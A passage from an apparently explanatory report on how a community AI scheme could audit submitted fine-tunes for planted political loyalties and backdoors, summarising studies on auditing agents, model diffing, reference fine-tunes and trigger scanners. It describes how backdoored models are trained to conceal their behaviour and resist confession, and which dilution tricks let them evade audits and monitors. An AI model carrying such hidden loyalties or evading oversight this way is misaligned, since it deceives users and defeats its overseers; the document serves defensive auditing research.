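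They then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they applied five fixed techniques: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text without the chat format, and model-written user turns. Each technique used ten prompts, sampled three times, which gives 150 answers per model and level. The percentages show how many of those answers revealed the loyalty:

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
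|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The trigger, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the trigger | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Direct questions worked best at level 4, with detection rates of 10 to 17 per cent depending on the model. At level 5 the auditor knows everything and asks only for confirmation, so that result is weak evidence about real audits. By the rule of three, no detections in 150 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 2 per cent, or somewhat more because the answers came from only 50 prompts.

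Another model judged the answers and counted an admission only if it identified the right politician, trigger and behaviour. Lamerton and Roger then checked every flagged answer by hand and confirmed 71 of 106. This strict scoring kept out invented confessions, and the untrained models scored zero at every level. But it also gave no credit for a vague admission, which might have led a human auditor to investigate further. At level 3, an auditor would have had to get the model to name the politician without having any hint of who it was.

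Petri did no better at the lower levels. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated audits for each model and level, and at levels 1 to 4 Petri's scores for the trained models were largely indistinguishable from those for untrained ones. At level 5, by hand count, the models showed the loyalty in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of the audits.

These rates are lower than the 70 per cent in the main evaluation, and they were lower still for three further models, for which Lamerton and Roger had mixed the harmful examples into much larger amounts of ordinary chat. Those models showed the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the evaluation conversations, but one showed it in only 3 of 20 level-5 Petri audits and the other two never did. The audits therefore missed the loyalty partly because it appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those in training. This is only partly reassuring, since Lamerton and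 Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable. The trigger also included signs that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe, so the behaviour might not have appeared if an audit was unconvincing.

### Telling a loyalty from a weak safeguard

The untrained 1.5B model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its level-5 audits, compared with 40 per cent for the model with the planted loyalty, because it was bad at refusing extreme requests. An auditor who had seen only its transcripts would have wrongly concluded that it had a planted loyalty.

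Two comparisons help to avoid this mistake. The first is with the base model, which shows how the fine-tune would have behaved without the contributor's training. The second tests the same fine-tune with different beneficiaries. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. With the fixed techniques, the model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent of the time for the others. In Petri audits, the real beneficiary stood out on three of the four scores.

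With 50 answers per politician, 18 per cent is nine answers and 8 per cent is four, and the margins of error overlap. The result is stronger evidence for the method than for any particular verdict. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, without telling the auditor the trigger, the difference disappeared.

The secretariat could combine the two by giving both the hill community's fine-tune and the base model the same water disputes, then repeating them with the estate and the other parties swapped. If only the fine-tune favours the upstream party, and only when that party is the estate, neither a general respect for property nor a weakness in the base model explains the result.

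### What the training data revealed

Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. They drew 100 conversations at random from each of the three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. The prompt didn't mention loyalties or politicians.

| Harmful share of the dataset | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually harmful |
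|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

They argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. However, each sample also contained two harmless conversations that the monitor gave its top rating. An honest contributor with ordinary chat data would probably also get about two flags per 100, so at the lowest share of harmful examples, a poisoned dataset differed from an honest one by only one flagged conversation. Samples of 100 should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 harmful examples, which suggests that the monitor gave its top rating to half of them or fewer. A larger sample would help with both problems.

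The task was also easier than it would be on the river, because a conversation that encourages political violence is alarming in itself. Lamerton and Roger also say that more sophisticated training data might evade such monitoring entirely. In any case, the secretariat doesn't have the hill community's data.

### The cost of searching

Without the data, an auditor has to guess both the beneficiary and the trigger. Let A be the set of possible beneficiaries and C the set of possible triggers, and let |A| and |C| be the number of entries in each. Testing every combination takes

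|A| × |C| × n

conversations, where n is the number for each pair. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 and conclude that the search is prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list.

Suppose the secretariat lists 30 possible beneficiaries, including the estate, the lenders, the parties and several officials, and 40 possible triggers. That makes 1,200 pairs, and at 20 conversations per pair, each fine-tune needs 24,000 conversations. Testing ten fine-tunes, plus the base model as a control, takes 264,000. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports a cost of about one dollar per automated audit. At that price per conversation, the search would cost roughly $264,000. If the tilt appears only when two of the 40 conditions hold at once, there are 780 possible triggers, and the cost rises almost twentyfold.

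The secretariat could save money by running fewer conversations for each pair. If the hidden behaviour appears half the time under the right conditions, five conversations will miss it only 3 per cent of the time. If it appears 15 per cent of the time, as in the best Petri result for the diluted models, five conversations will miss it 44 per cent of the time and 20 will miss it 4 per cent.

A long list also produces false alarms. An honest fine-tune might seem to favour whichever party the auditor names in 6 per cent of conversations, about the rate for the substitute politicians in Lamerton and Roger's control. At that rate, with 20 conversations for each of 1,200 pairs, chance alone would produce about seven pairs with five or more suspicious answers. The secretariat would have to test those pairs again before accusing anybody, but this would take little work compared with the original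 search.

A carefully trained model gives an auditor no sign that they are getting closer to identifying whom it favours. Lamerton and Roger also trained a less selective 7B model, which showed the loyalty in 19 per cent of conversations about other politicians, or perhaps 13 per cent after correcting for the judge's errors. It did so most often for politicians who resembled the real beneficiary, including in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them. An auditor could have started from that politician and worked towards the right one. The three main models almost never showed the loyalty in conversations about similar politicians.

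Local knowledge can shorten the list far more than any of these adjustments, because people in the valley know who would gain from a biased assistant. Pairing five parties who have money or land at stake with three kinds of office work (letters, advice and mediation) gives 15 pairs, or 300 conversations per fine-tune. This list would include the pairing of the estate with mediation, but it would miss a beneficiary nobody in the valley had thought of.

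### Auditors that can read the data

Egler and colleagues gave their automated auditor much more access. They studied a service that lets customers fine-tune a company's model, where the company sees the customer's training data and can question both the original and the fine-tuned model. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, chose which tools to use, then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

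Egler and colleagues tested eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, with 20 audits of each for every set of tools. The harmful ones included a model with a backdoor and two that gave harmful answers in code. For each set of tools, they measured how many audits of harmful models scored above a threshold that only 1 per cent of the audits of harmless models exceeded:

| What the auditor could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected |
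|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% |
| Questions and training data, ten audits reviewed by an eleventh | 50.7% |
| All tools, including a test adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2% |

The training data helped because the auditor could use it to decide what to ask. In several audits, the auditor found the trigger in the training examples, put it into a question and got the harmful answer. It also learned one of the codes from a few examples and used it to question the model. Without the data, questioning was almost useless, even though the auditor could compare the fine-tune with its base model.

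The false positive rate is based on only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models, so a rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with all tools fell from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent, though the team of ten auditors and a reviewer still achieved 49.4 per cent.

The harmless models that received high scores are a particular concern for a community scheme. One was fine-tuned in Kashmiri, a language with little training text, and occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. These failures were real, though the responses were not very helpful, and they came from ordinary training with no ill intent. Small language communities are among the groups that such a scheme is most meant to attract, and an auditor like this one might flag their models more often than others.

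### Hidden habits that show in ordinary answers

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditors without access to training data and got better results. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were broad habits, such as flattering the user. Others depended on the subject, such as scepticism about AI regulation in discussions of particular laws, or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models were trained further, which made them less likely to confess.

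Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They counted a run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Prefilling, model-written user turns and unformatted text each made almost no difference by themselves. When a helper model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time for these methods, success rose to 51.6 per cent for prefilling, 53.2 per cent for user turns and 58.0 per cent for unformatted text. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the methods that used the helper model.

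One of the conditional behaviours shows why having the model write user turns can be useful. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting. But when the model had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator tested how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model.

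Extra information could also mislead the investigator. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of Petri conversations based on the default seeds, its success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. It recognised the model's habit of deferring to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it missed other habits it would normally have found, because it questioned the model only about a third as often and asked many of those questions about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The seeds had led Petri to look for dramatic misconduct, but most of the hidden behaviours were not of that kind.

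How the models were trained affected the investigator's success more than most of the tools did. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations. They also used a weaker and a stronger form of training against confession. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the weaker form, and in 22.2 per cent on conversation-trained models with the stronger form. For the latter group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A dishonest contributor who knows about the audit can choose how to train, so the lower success rate is the better guide for a screener.

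### Why the results differ

Access to the data explains much of the gap between the studies. Egler and colleagues' auditor did well when it could read the data. When it could only ask questions, its result of 1.4 per cent was close to the zeros that Lamerton and Roger found at their first three levels. The secretariat has no data, so it too can only ask questions. In federated training, *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a server's general tests of performance and harmful output missed most malicious updates designed to pass them.

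Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator had no data either, but many of its targets showed their behaviour in ordinary answers. A model that flatters everybody will do so within a few messages, whatever the auditor asks, but a model that acts only when a would-be extremist supports one particular politician may not reveal this in thousands of conversations.

The studies also define success differently. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark provides no false positive rate, and the investigator had ten guesses. For both reasons, the 58 per cent is not a detection rate that a screener could expect among mostly honest submissions. Lamerton and Roger counted only exact answers, which lowers their figures.

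Better auditors may improve all of these results. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 date from 2025, and the choice of auditor mattered in Egler and colleagues' tests. But even a better auditor would need a reason to ask about the subject on which the model's values had changed.

How easily an auditor could detect a bias in the hill community's adapter depends largely on how broad the bias is. An auditor using varied prompts has a fair chance of noticing a general bias towards large landholders, but probably needs a lead to find a backdoor. To find a lead, the secretariat could have the fine-tune and the base model each write several hundred user messages, then compare the subjects. If the fine-tune wrote about disputes with an upstream estate more often than the base model did, that would justify a set of Petri audits, with other landholders as controls. More disputes about water alone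 would be weak evidence, since an honest river community would train on those too.

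## Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

The secretariat has the weights of both the hill community's fine-tune and the base model, so it can look for leads without first guessing which subject to investigate. *Model diffing* means comparing a fine-tune with its base model, in weights, activations or outputs, to learn what training changed. The comparison is a simple subtraction, but it produces millions of numbers that are hard to interpret, and a screener needs something like a list of words.

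### Differences in weights

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. For each token, it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers called *activations*. Several dozen layers process this list in turn, each adding to the numbers in it. The model then converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

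Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examine the two matrices in each layer that write to the list. Let ΔW be the update to one of these matrices. When the matrix receives an input a, the fine-tune writes an extra ΔW·a that the base model would not have written. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits the update into parts and puts the largest first:

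ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Here v₁ is a pattern that the input may contain, and v₁·a measures how strongly the pattern is present. The *direction* u₁ is a fixed combination of increases and decreases that the fine-tune applies to the running list when the pattern is present, and σ₁ sets the strength of this change. Zhong and Raghunathan's central claim is that the directions with the largest σ correspond to the behaviours that training added.

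This is easier with adapters because the product AB of an adapter with r = 8 has at most eight such parts per matrix, so a screener can examine all of them. A full fine-tune may have thousands. But a part may not match a single behaviour, and a slight bias towards the estate could be spread over several parts that mostly concern elders and customary law.

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to detect unusual inputs. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tune, record how closely its activations line up with each direction, and flag any later input that produces a value outside the recorded range. They tested this on nine kinds of backdoored model. In eight, the method flagged at least 93 per cent of the answers to triggered prompts, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent on ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger included "2024"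 and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. The result was much better with different trigger words.

They also prove a limit on false alarms. With t directions and n ordinary conversations, the rate is at most about

2t/n

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1 per cent takes 256,000 conversations. The rate may well be lower in practice, but a secretariat with a few thousand old letters would not have that guarantee.

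This alarm flags individual inputs, so it could go off in a district office when a letter containing the trigger arrives, but before admission it can find only behaviour that occurs in the text the screener runs. To see what it would find without a suspicion to test, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used open models. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations at each extreme in at most ten words. Six of the directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned politics, mostly Chinese political essays, and none did in OLMo or Llama 3.1. Qwen does follow the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan.

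The OLMo result is a reason for caution, however. OLMo's developers published its training data, and 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the sampled examples were political. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour, which is plausible. But a screener who finds no political direction in a fine-tune can't tell whether training left the model's political behaviour unchanged or the method missed a change.

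### Turning a direction into words

A screener can also read a direction without running any text. The *logit lens* treats the direction as if it were the model's final running list and calculates the score it would give each token:

score of token t = wₜ · norm(x)

where x is the direction, norm is the model's last rescaling step and wₜ is the row of numbers for token t in the model's output matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. For a model with a hidden habit of mentioning whales, a good reading would have "whale" near the top.

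The trouble is that a direction written in the tenth layer still has to pass through all the later ones, which may amplify it or turn it into something else. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, allows for this. It measures how a small change in the running list at a given layer alters the list at the end. For one position in one text, the answer is a table of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. Averaging over many texts and positions gives a single matrix J for each layer, and the score becomes

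score of token t = wₜ · norm(J·x)

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, a 2026 paper, uses the lens to read a direction in two ways. One ranks the whole vocabulary by how well each token matches the direction, and the other rebuilds the direction from a handful of tokens.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that J-lens readings become uninformative in the later layers and that the method works mainly on single tokens. "Customary law" could therefore appear only as fragments. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a reading describes what an internal state inclines a model to say and is not evidence that the model uses the information.

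Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens is a refinement that reduces noise. It sorts the activations into eight clusters, averages each cluster separately, and gives more weight to the clusters that produce sensible readings on test problems. These problems have a known intermediate step, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Both lenses are fitted to the base model, so the secretariat would need to fit only one lens, once, to read all ten adapters.

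### Differences in activations on ordinary text

Training on a narrow subject changes how a model processes text on every other subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on this effect. They ran a fine-tune and its base model on 10,000 pieces of text that had nothing to do with the training, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

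δⱼ = average over texts of [ hⱼ(fine-tune) − hⱼ(base model) ]

where hⱼ is the running list at token j in the middle layer. They read δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the difference into the model during a simple repetition exercise and records which token comes out. They also *steered* the fine-tune, which means adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it writes.

The method can reveal a preference that never appears in the training data. In one example, a model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model offered a cosy cat coffee.

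Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tunes with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one was the cat lover. An investigating agent, GPT-5, received the word lists and the steered answers and had to describe what each model's training was for. Other agents could only chat with the fine-tune and the base model. A grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject:

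| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The gain is large, but most of the successes were only partial. An agent might identify cake baking as the topic of a model's training without identifying the false facts the model had learned. Similarly, the secretariat might find out only that the hill community's adapter has something to do with water.

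Minder and colleagues argue that the trace is so easy to read because the training examples all share a theme. A model can then improve its predictions by favoring that theme on every input, even where it doesn't belong. Mixing unrelated text into the training therefore largely removes the trace. One part of unrelated text to ten parts of training data reduced it considerably, and with equal parts no agent averaged above grade 2. Broad training, such as that used to turn a raw model into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

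This is discouraging for a community scheme, because an honest community would probably train on letters, advice, stories and quarrels, and might add general text to preserve the model's other abilities. The trace could then be faint whether or not the adapter contained a hidden value change, so the secretariat could not use a faint trace to clear a contributor or to suspect one.

### Differences in output probabilities

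Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. These raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities, are called logits. For a token v after a piece of text x, the difference is

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tune − logit of v in the base model

The method lists the 100 tokens with the largest increase at every position in a set of ordinary texts, then ranks all tokens by how often they were listed. The suggested settings are 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, so a token can be listed at most 30,000 times. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token would be listed about 20 times by chance.

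The ranking can reveal a change too slight to show in what the model writes. If training moved "estate" from the 5,000th most likely next word to the 500th, neither model would use it in a letter about a school roof, but Diff Mining might still count the rise. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining turned up more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data. Their investigating agent also scored higher with Diff Mining.

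A single ranking runs several changes together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the increases into a large table M, with one row for each position in the texts and one column for each token, and approximate it as

M ≈ W × H

where W and H are smaller tables without negative numbers. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python programming, one group was about professional baking and another mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. An honest adapter will produce such by-products too, and somebody has to recognise them.

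In Kocher and colleagues' most realistic test, the model had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training systems reward, and then to conceal them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them. It could not show what the model believed about chocolate, and the researchers used the full list of beliefs to match words to them.

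Diff Mining did not reveal a belief about colour words in Spanish answers when run on general web text, but it did when run on Spanish and multilingual texts. The secretariat should therefore run it on old office letters, including many about disputes, as well as on general text.

### Five backdoors in one model

These studies used different models and different measures of success, so their results can't be compared directly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran all three kinds of comparison on the same fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They planted five backdoors. A fixed string made one model repeat a hostile sentence and another mention whales in its answers. A rare word made a third comply with harmful requests. A topic triggered the other two. One mentioned whales whenever the prompt was about classical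 music, and the other described Elon Musk negatively whenever the prompt was about him.

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once as a full fine-tune and once as an adapter, which brought the total to six fine-tunes. Each also had a variant trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, making 12 settings. For the weight comparison, they took the top directions from each layer and decoded them into words.

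Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that described the hidden behaviour. The table shows the scores for the six ordinary fine-tunes. The last column gives the score for a control model, which Petrowitsch and colleagues trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, ADL | Outputs, Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
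|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence after a string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales when the topic is classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, adapter | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens was the best single method. It put a target word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, which is the closest of the five to a hidden value change.

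Rank 20 is still far better than chance. This backdoor had 12 target words, including "poor", "reckless" and "failures", and in a random ordering the highest-ranked of them would be at about rank 5,600 on average. But an auditor reading down the list would see 19 other words before the first target word, and might overlook it.

Some of the variants left so little trace on ordinary text that the activation and output comparisons no longer detected the behaviour. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, Diff Mining's score worsened from 1 to 8,582, while the weight comparison still put a whale word first. In other variants the weight comparison failed, with scores of 101 and 261, while Diff Mining still put a whale word first. No single method worked on all the variants, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both families. They don't claim this would catch every backdoor,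 since some are undetectable in principle.

The score is useful for comparing methods but not for detection, because someone has to choose the target words in advance. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose them by comparing the backdoored model's triggered answers with its control's answers, but a screener has neither the trigger nor the control. Every fine-tune produces a ranking with some word at the top, so a person has to read the list and decide which words are suspicious. Without that decision, there is no false positive rate to measure.

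For four of the five backdoors, the target words ranked far down in the control, so the comparison had picked up the hidden behaviour and not just the subject of the training prompts. The control for the Musk backdoor discussed him as often, but neutrally, and words of negative judgement did not rank near the top. A reader could be misled about harmful compliance, however, because the control had learned to refuse harmful requests, and words of refusal ranked high in it too. With the adapter, the control scored 2 and the backdoored model 1. The comparison showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

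This failure matters for the river scheme because it involved the only adapter among the six fine-tunes. The cause may be the backdoor and not the adapter, since the full fine-tune with the same backdoor was also hard to separate from its control. Either way, the study provides little evidence that weight comparison works on adapters, which the secretariat will receive.

Petrowitsch and colleagues had similar trouble when they looked for the trigger. They ranked tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. A trigger word ranked first or second for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk, but one also ranked in the top three in the controls. The ranking shows which tokens a fine-tune has learned to detect, so a screener still has to test each candidate word in ordinary prompts to see whether the answers change.

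The experiment was also easier than real screening because triggered examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data. If an estate's agent added a few dozen settlements to thousands of honest examples, the largest directions would mostly reflect the honest examples. The study covers one model of one size, with one training run for each fine-tune, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating small differences in rank as ties.

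### Separating declared from undeclared change

Most research on backdoors treats the base model as the standard of good behaviour and any marked departure from it as suspicious, but contributors to a community scheme are supposed to depart from it. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an honest fine-tune that teaches the same content as a backdoor, such as a model openly trained to talk about whales. They expect that the same words would rank high. The secretariat would normally be examining honest fine-tunes of this kind.

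The difference between a submission and the base model has three parts:

submission − base model = declared change + undeclared change + by-products

The by-products of fine-tuning include the trainer's writing style, the local language and the habits of whoever wrote the examples. Model diffing shows all the changes together, but the screener is looking only for the undeclared ones.

Suppose the secretariat runs the weight comparison and Diff Mining on the hill community's adapter, and these invented words come out near the top:

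| Words | Declared change that would explain them | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| elder, custom, ancestors | More respect for elders and customary law | |
| lender, interest, careful | More caution about outside lenders | |
| channel, intake, upstream | None | Examples from ordinary life on a river |
| estate, established | None | Honest quarrels with the estate, or a tilt towards it |

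The declaration explains the first two rows. It has to be on file before anybody sees the words, because a contributor who has seen "estate" on the list can easily think of a reason for it. Any river community would produce the third row.

The word "estate" is a useful lead, but it doesn't show whether the adapter favours or opposes the estate, since either bias would raise the word as much. Words of judgement would be more informative, as they were for the Musk backdoor, but this adapter's are "established" and "requests", which are common in official letters. The secretariat might not notice them unless it already suspected the estate.

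A hidden change would be even harder to find if it were on the same subject as the declared one. If the adapter were cautious about every lender except the estate's own credit office, its top words would be "lender", "interest" and "careful", and all three would seem to follow from the declared change.

The words can therefore only suggest what to test. Having seen "estate", the secretariat can give both models the same water disputes with the estate and then a farmers' cooperative upstream, and count how often the proposed settlement leaves the upstream intake untouched. With invented results:

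| | Estate upstream | Cooperative upstream | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Fine-tune | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

The tilt that training added is the fine-tune's gap minus the base model's:

(75 − 45) − (40 − 38) = 28 points

This leaves out any bias the base model already had and any declared change that applies to both parties. For example, a declared respect for elders might make the fine-tune more willing to leave old arrangements alone, whoever is upstream. That would explain the rise from 38 to 45 per cent but not the rest.

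A gap may still have a legitimate explanation, such as a declared rule that favours whoever dug the first channel. The secretariat can test this by rewriting half of the disputes so that the cooperative dug first. A fine-tune that follows the declared rule will favour the cooperative in those disputes, while one with a hidden loyalty will keep favouring the estate.

The number of disputes needed depends on the size of the tilt. With 100 independent disputes behind each percentage, the standard error of the result is about 9.5 points, so a tilt of 28 points would stand out clearly. The secretariat would need nearly 1,500 disputes for each percentage before a tilt of 5 points reached twice its standard error. That many is feasible for testing one suspicion but not for testing every word on the list.

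### Matched reference fine-tunes

Instead of explaining the declared change away word by word, the screener can try to subtract it. It trains a *reference fine-tune* from the same base model, with the declared values and nothing else, and compares the submission with that:

submission − reference = undeclared change + mismatch in the declared change + mismatch in by-products

If the reference is good, both mismatches are small. "Elder" and "lender" drop down the list because both models have learned them, and "estate" stays. This method is only approximate, since changes in a model's behaviour aren't strictly additive, but it addresses the problem that the controls revealed. Petrowitsch and colleagues used controls that resemble such references, but they compared every model with the base model and never compared a backdoored model with its control. It is therefore unknown how much a direct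 comparison would have helped with the refusal words.

Without the hill community's training data, the secretariat would have to write its own examples from the declaration, preferably with community members who had no part in training the adapter. These examples would differ from the community's own in how the elders speak and what the disputes are about, and those differences would appear as undeclared changes. To estimate how much difference is normal, the secretariat could train two reference models on examples from different writers and compare them with each other. A submission that differs from both references no more than they differ from each other gives no cause for concern. One that differs more should be examined more closely rather than rejected, because an outsider's examples are likely to miss things that matter to the community. If the secretariat treated every difference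 as an undeclared change, its false positive rate would be highest for the communities it understands least.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, get round the lack of data by training the reference to imitate the submission. They take a clean model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and adjust the clean model until its activations match those of the suspect. The training minimises

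average over prompts of the sum over layers of ‖h(reference) − h(suspect)‖²

The reference model learns the suspect's general habits, but not a behaviour that none of the prompts triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which their activations still differ. Prompts similar to the trigger also tend to produce differences, so a screener may learn roughly what triggers the behaviour without finding the exact condition.

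Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model with a political backdoor that made it favour redistribution only when a prompt both claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a policy position. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by the remaining difference and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant groups came near the top. The first ten places scored 0.32, well above the 0.02 for a random order. This was the weakest result among the four backdoors they had built themselves; an obsession with Harry Potter, for instance, scored 0.74. They had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. They report that an attacker who knew about the method could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but they tested only one such attack, which they designed themselves.

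The secretariat could adapt this to declared changes by choosing which topics the matching prompts cover. Suppose they cover elders, customary law and lenders, but leave out water disputes and the estate. The reference will then learn the declared values from the adapter itself, in the community's own style. It will have no direct examples of how the adapter handles the omitted topics, so a difference there will stand out. This requires one short training run for each submission.

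The remaining differences still need interpretation. The adapter may also differ from the reference on funerals or inheritance, because the community has views on them and the matching prompts didn't cover them. And the method works only for behaviour that is absent from the matching prompts. If the adapter slightly favours large landholders in everything it writes about land and credit, the reference will copy that bias along with the style, and the difference will disappear. To detect that kind of bias, the secretariat would need a reference trained from the declaration, without anything learned from the adapter.

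## Scanning for triggers and planted responses

Model diffing gives the secretariat a list of words to interpret. A backdoor scanner is more convenient because it gives each model a score, and the screener treats any model above a threshold as backdoored. Many scanners do not require the screener to suspect a particular subject, because they are built on the assumption that a backdoor pairs a fixed string in the prompt with a fixed response. They search for the traces that such a pairing leaves.

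The methods differ mainly in what the screener has to supply:

| Method | Input | Knowledge needed beforehand | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Weights and ordinary prompts | The possible planted responses | A string that forces one of them |
| Response recovery | Next-token probabilities and ordinary prompts | None, if the response is a fixed text | The planted text and a score |
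| Leak extraction | Weights and chat format | A way to measure the kind of behaviour | A working trigger |
| Copying test | Chat access | The kind of response planted | The share of prompts on which the model copies it |
| Adapter classifier | Adapter weights | Many adapters labelled clean or backdoored | A label |
| Linear probe | Activations | Prompts that set off the backdoor | A score for each prompt |

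### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works well on image classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. For each answer, the screener searches for a small patch of pixels that makes the model give that answer for almost any picture. A patch that succeeds on most pictures is probably a planted trigger. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in ARGUS, a system for groups that train a model together without a central server. Models without a trigger sometimes yield such patches too, so participants compare theirs. Patches recovered from a real trigger resemble one another, while false alarms look like unrelated noise. On three image datasets, ARGUS cut the attack success rate from over 70 per cent to below 7.

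A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can give 32,000⁷ possible responses of seven tokens, and the screener would have to find a trigger for the right one. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried searching for the trigger and the response together. They planted a known pair in a model and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with an error of about 4.5, though the true pair had an error of 0.1. On a larger collection of models, five such methods averaged an AUROC of about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5.

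The method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) requires a small set of clean prompts for each response an attacker might have planted. It also excludes words that naturally lead to a response, such as "magnificent", which moves a review towards "positive" in any sensible model. A community fine-tune has many such words. For example, "elder" is supposed to move the hill community's answers towards deference. The secretariat could use the declaration to exclude these words, but would then miss a trigger that used one of them.

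### Recovering the planted response

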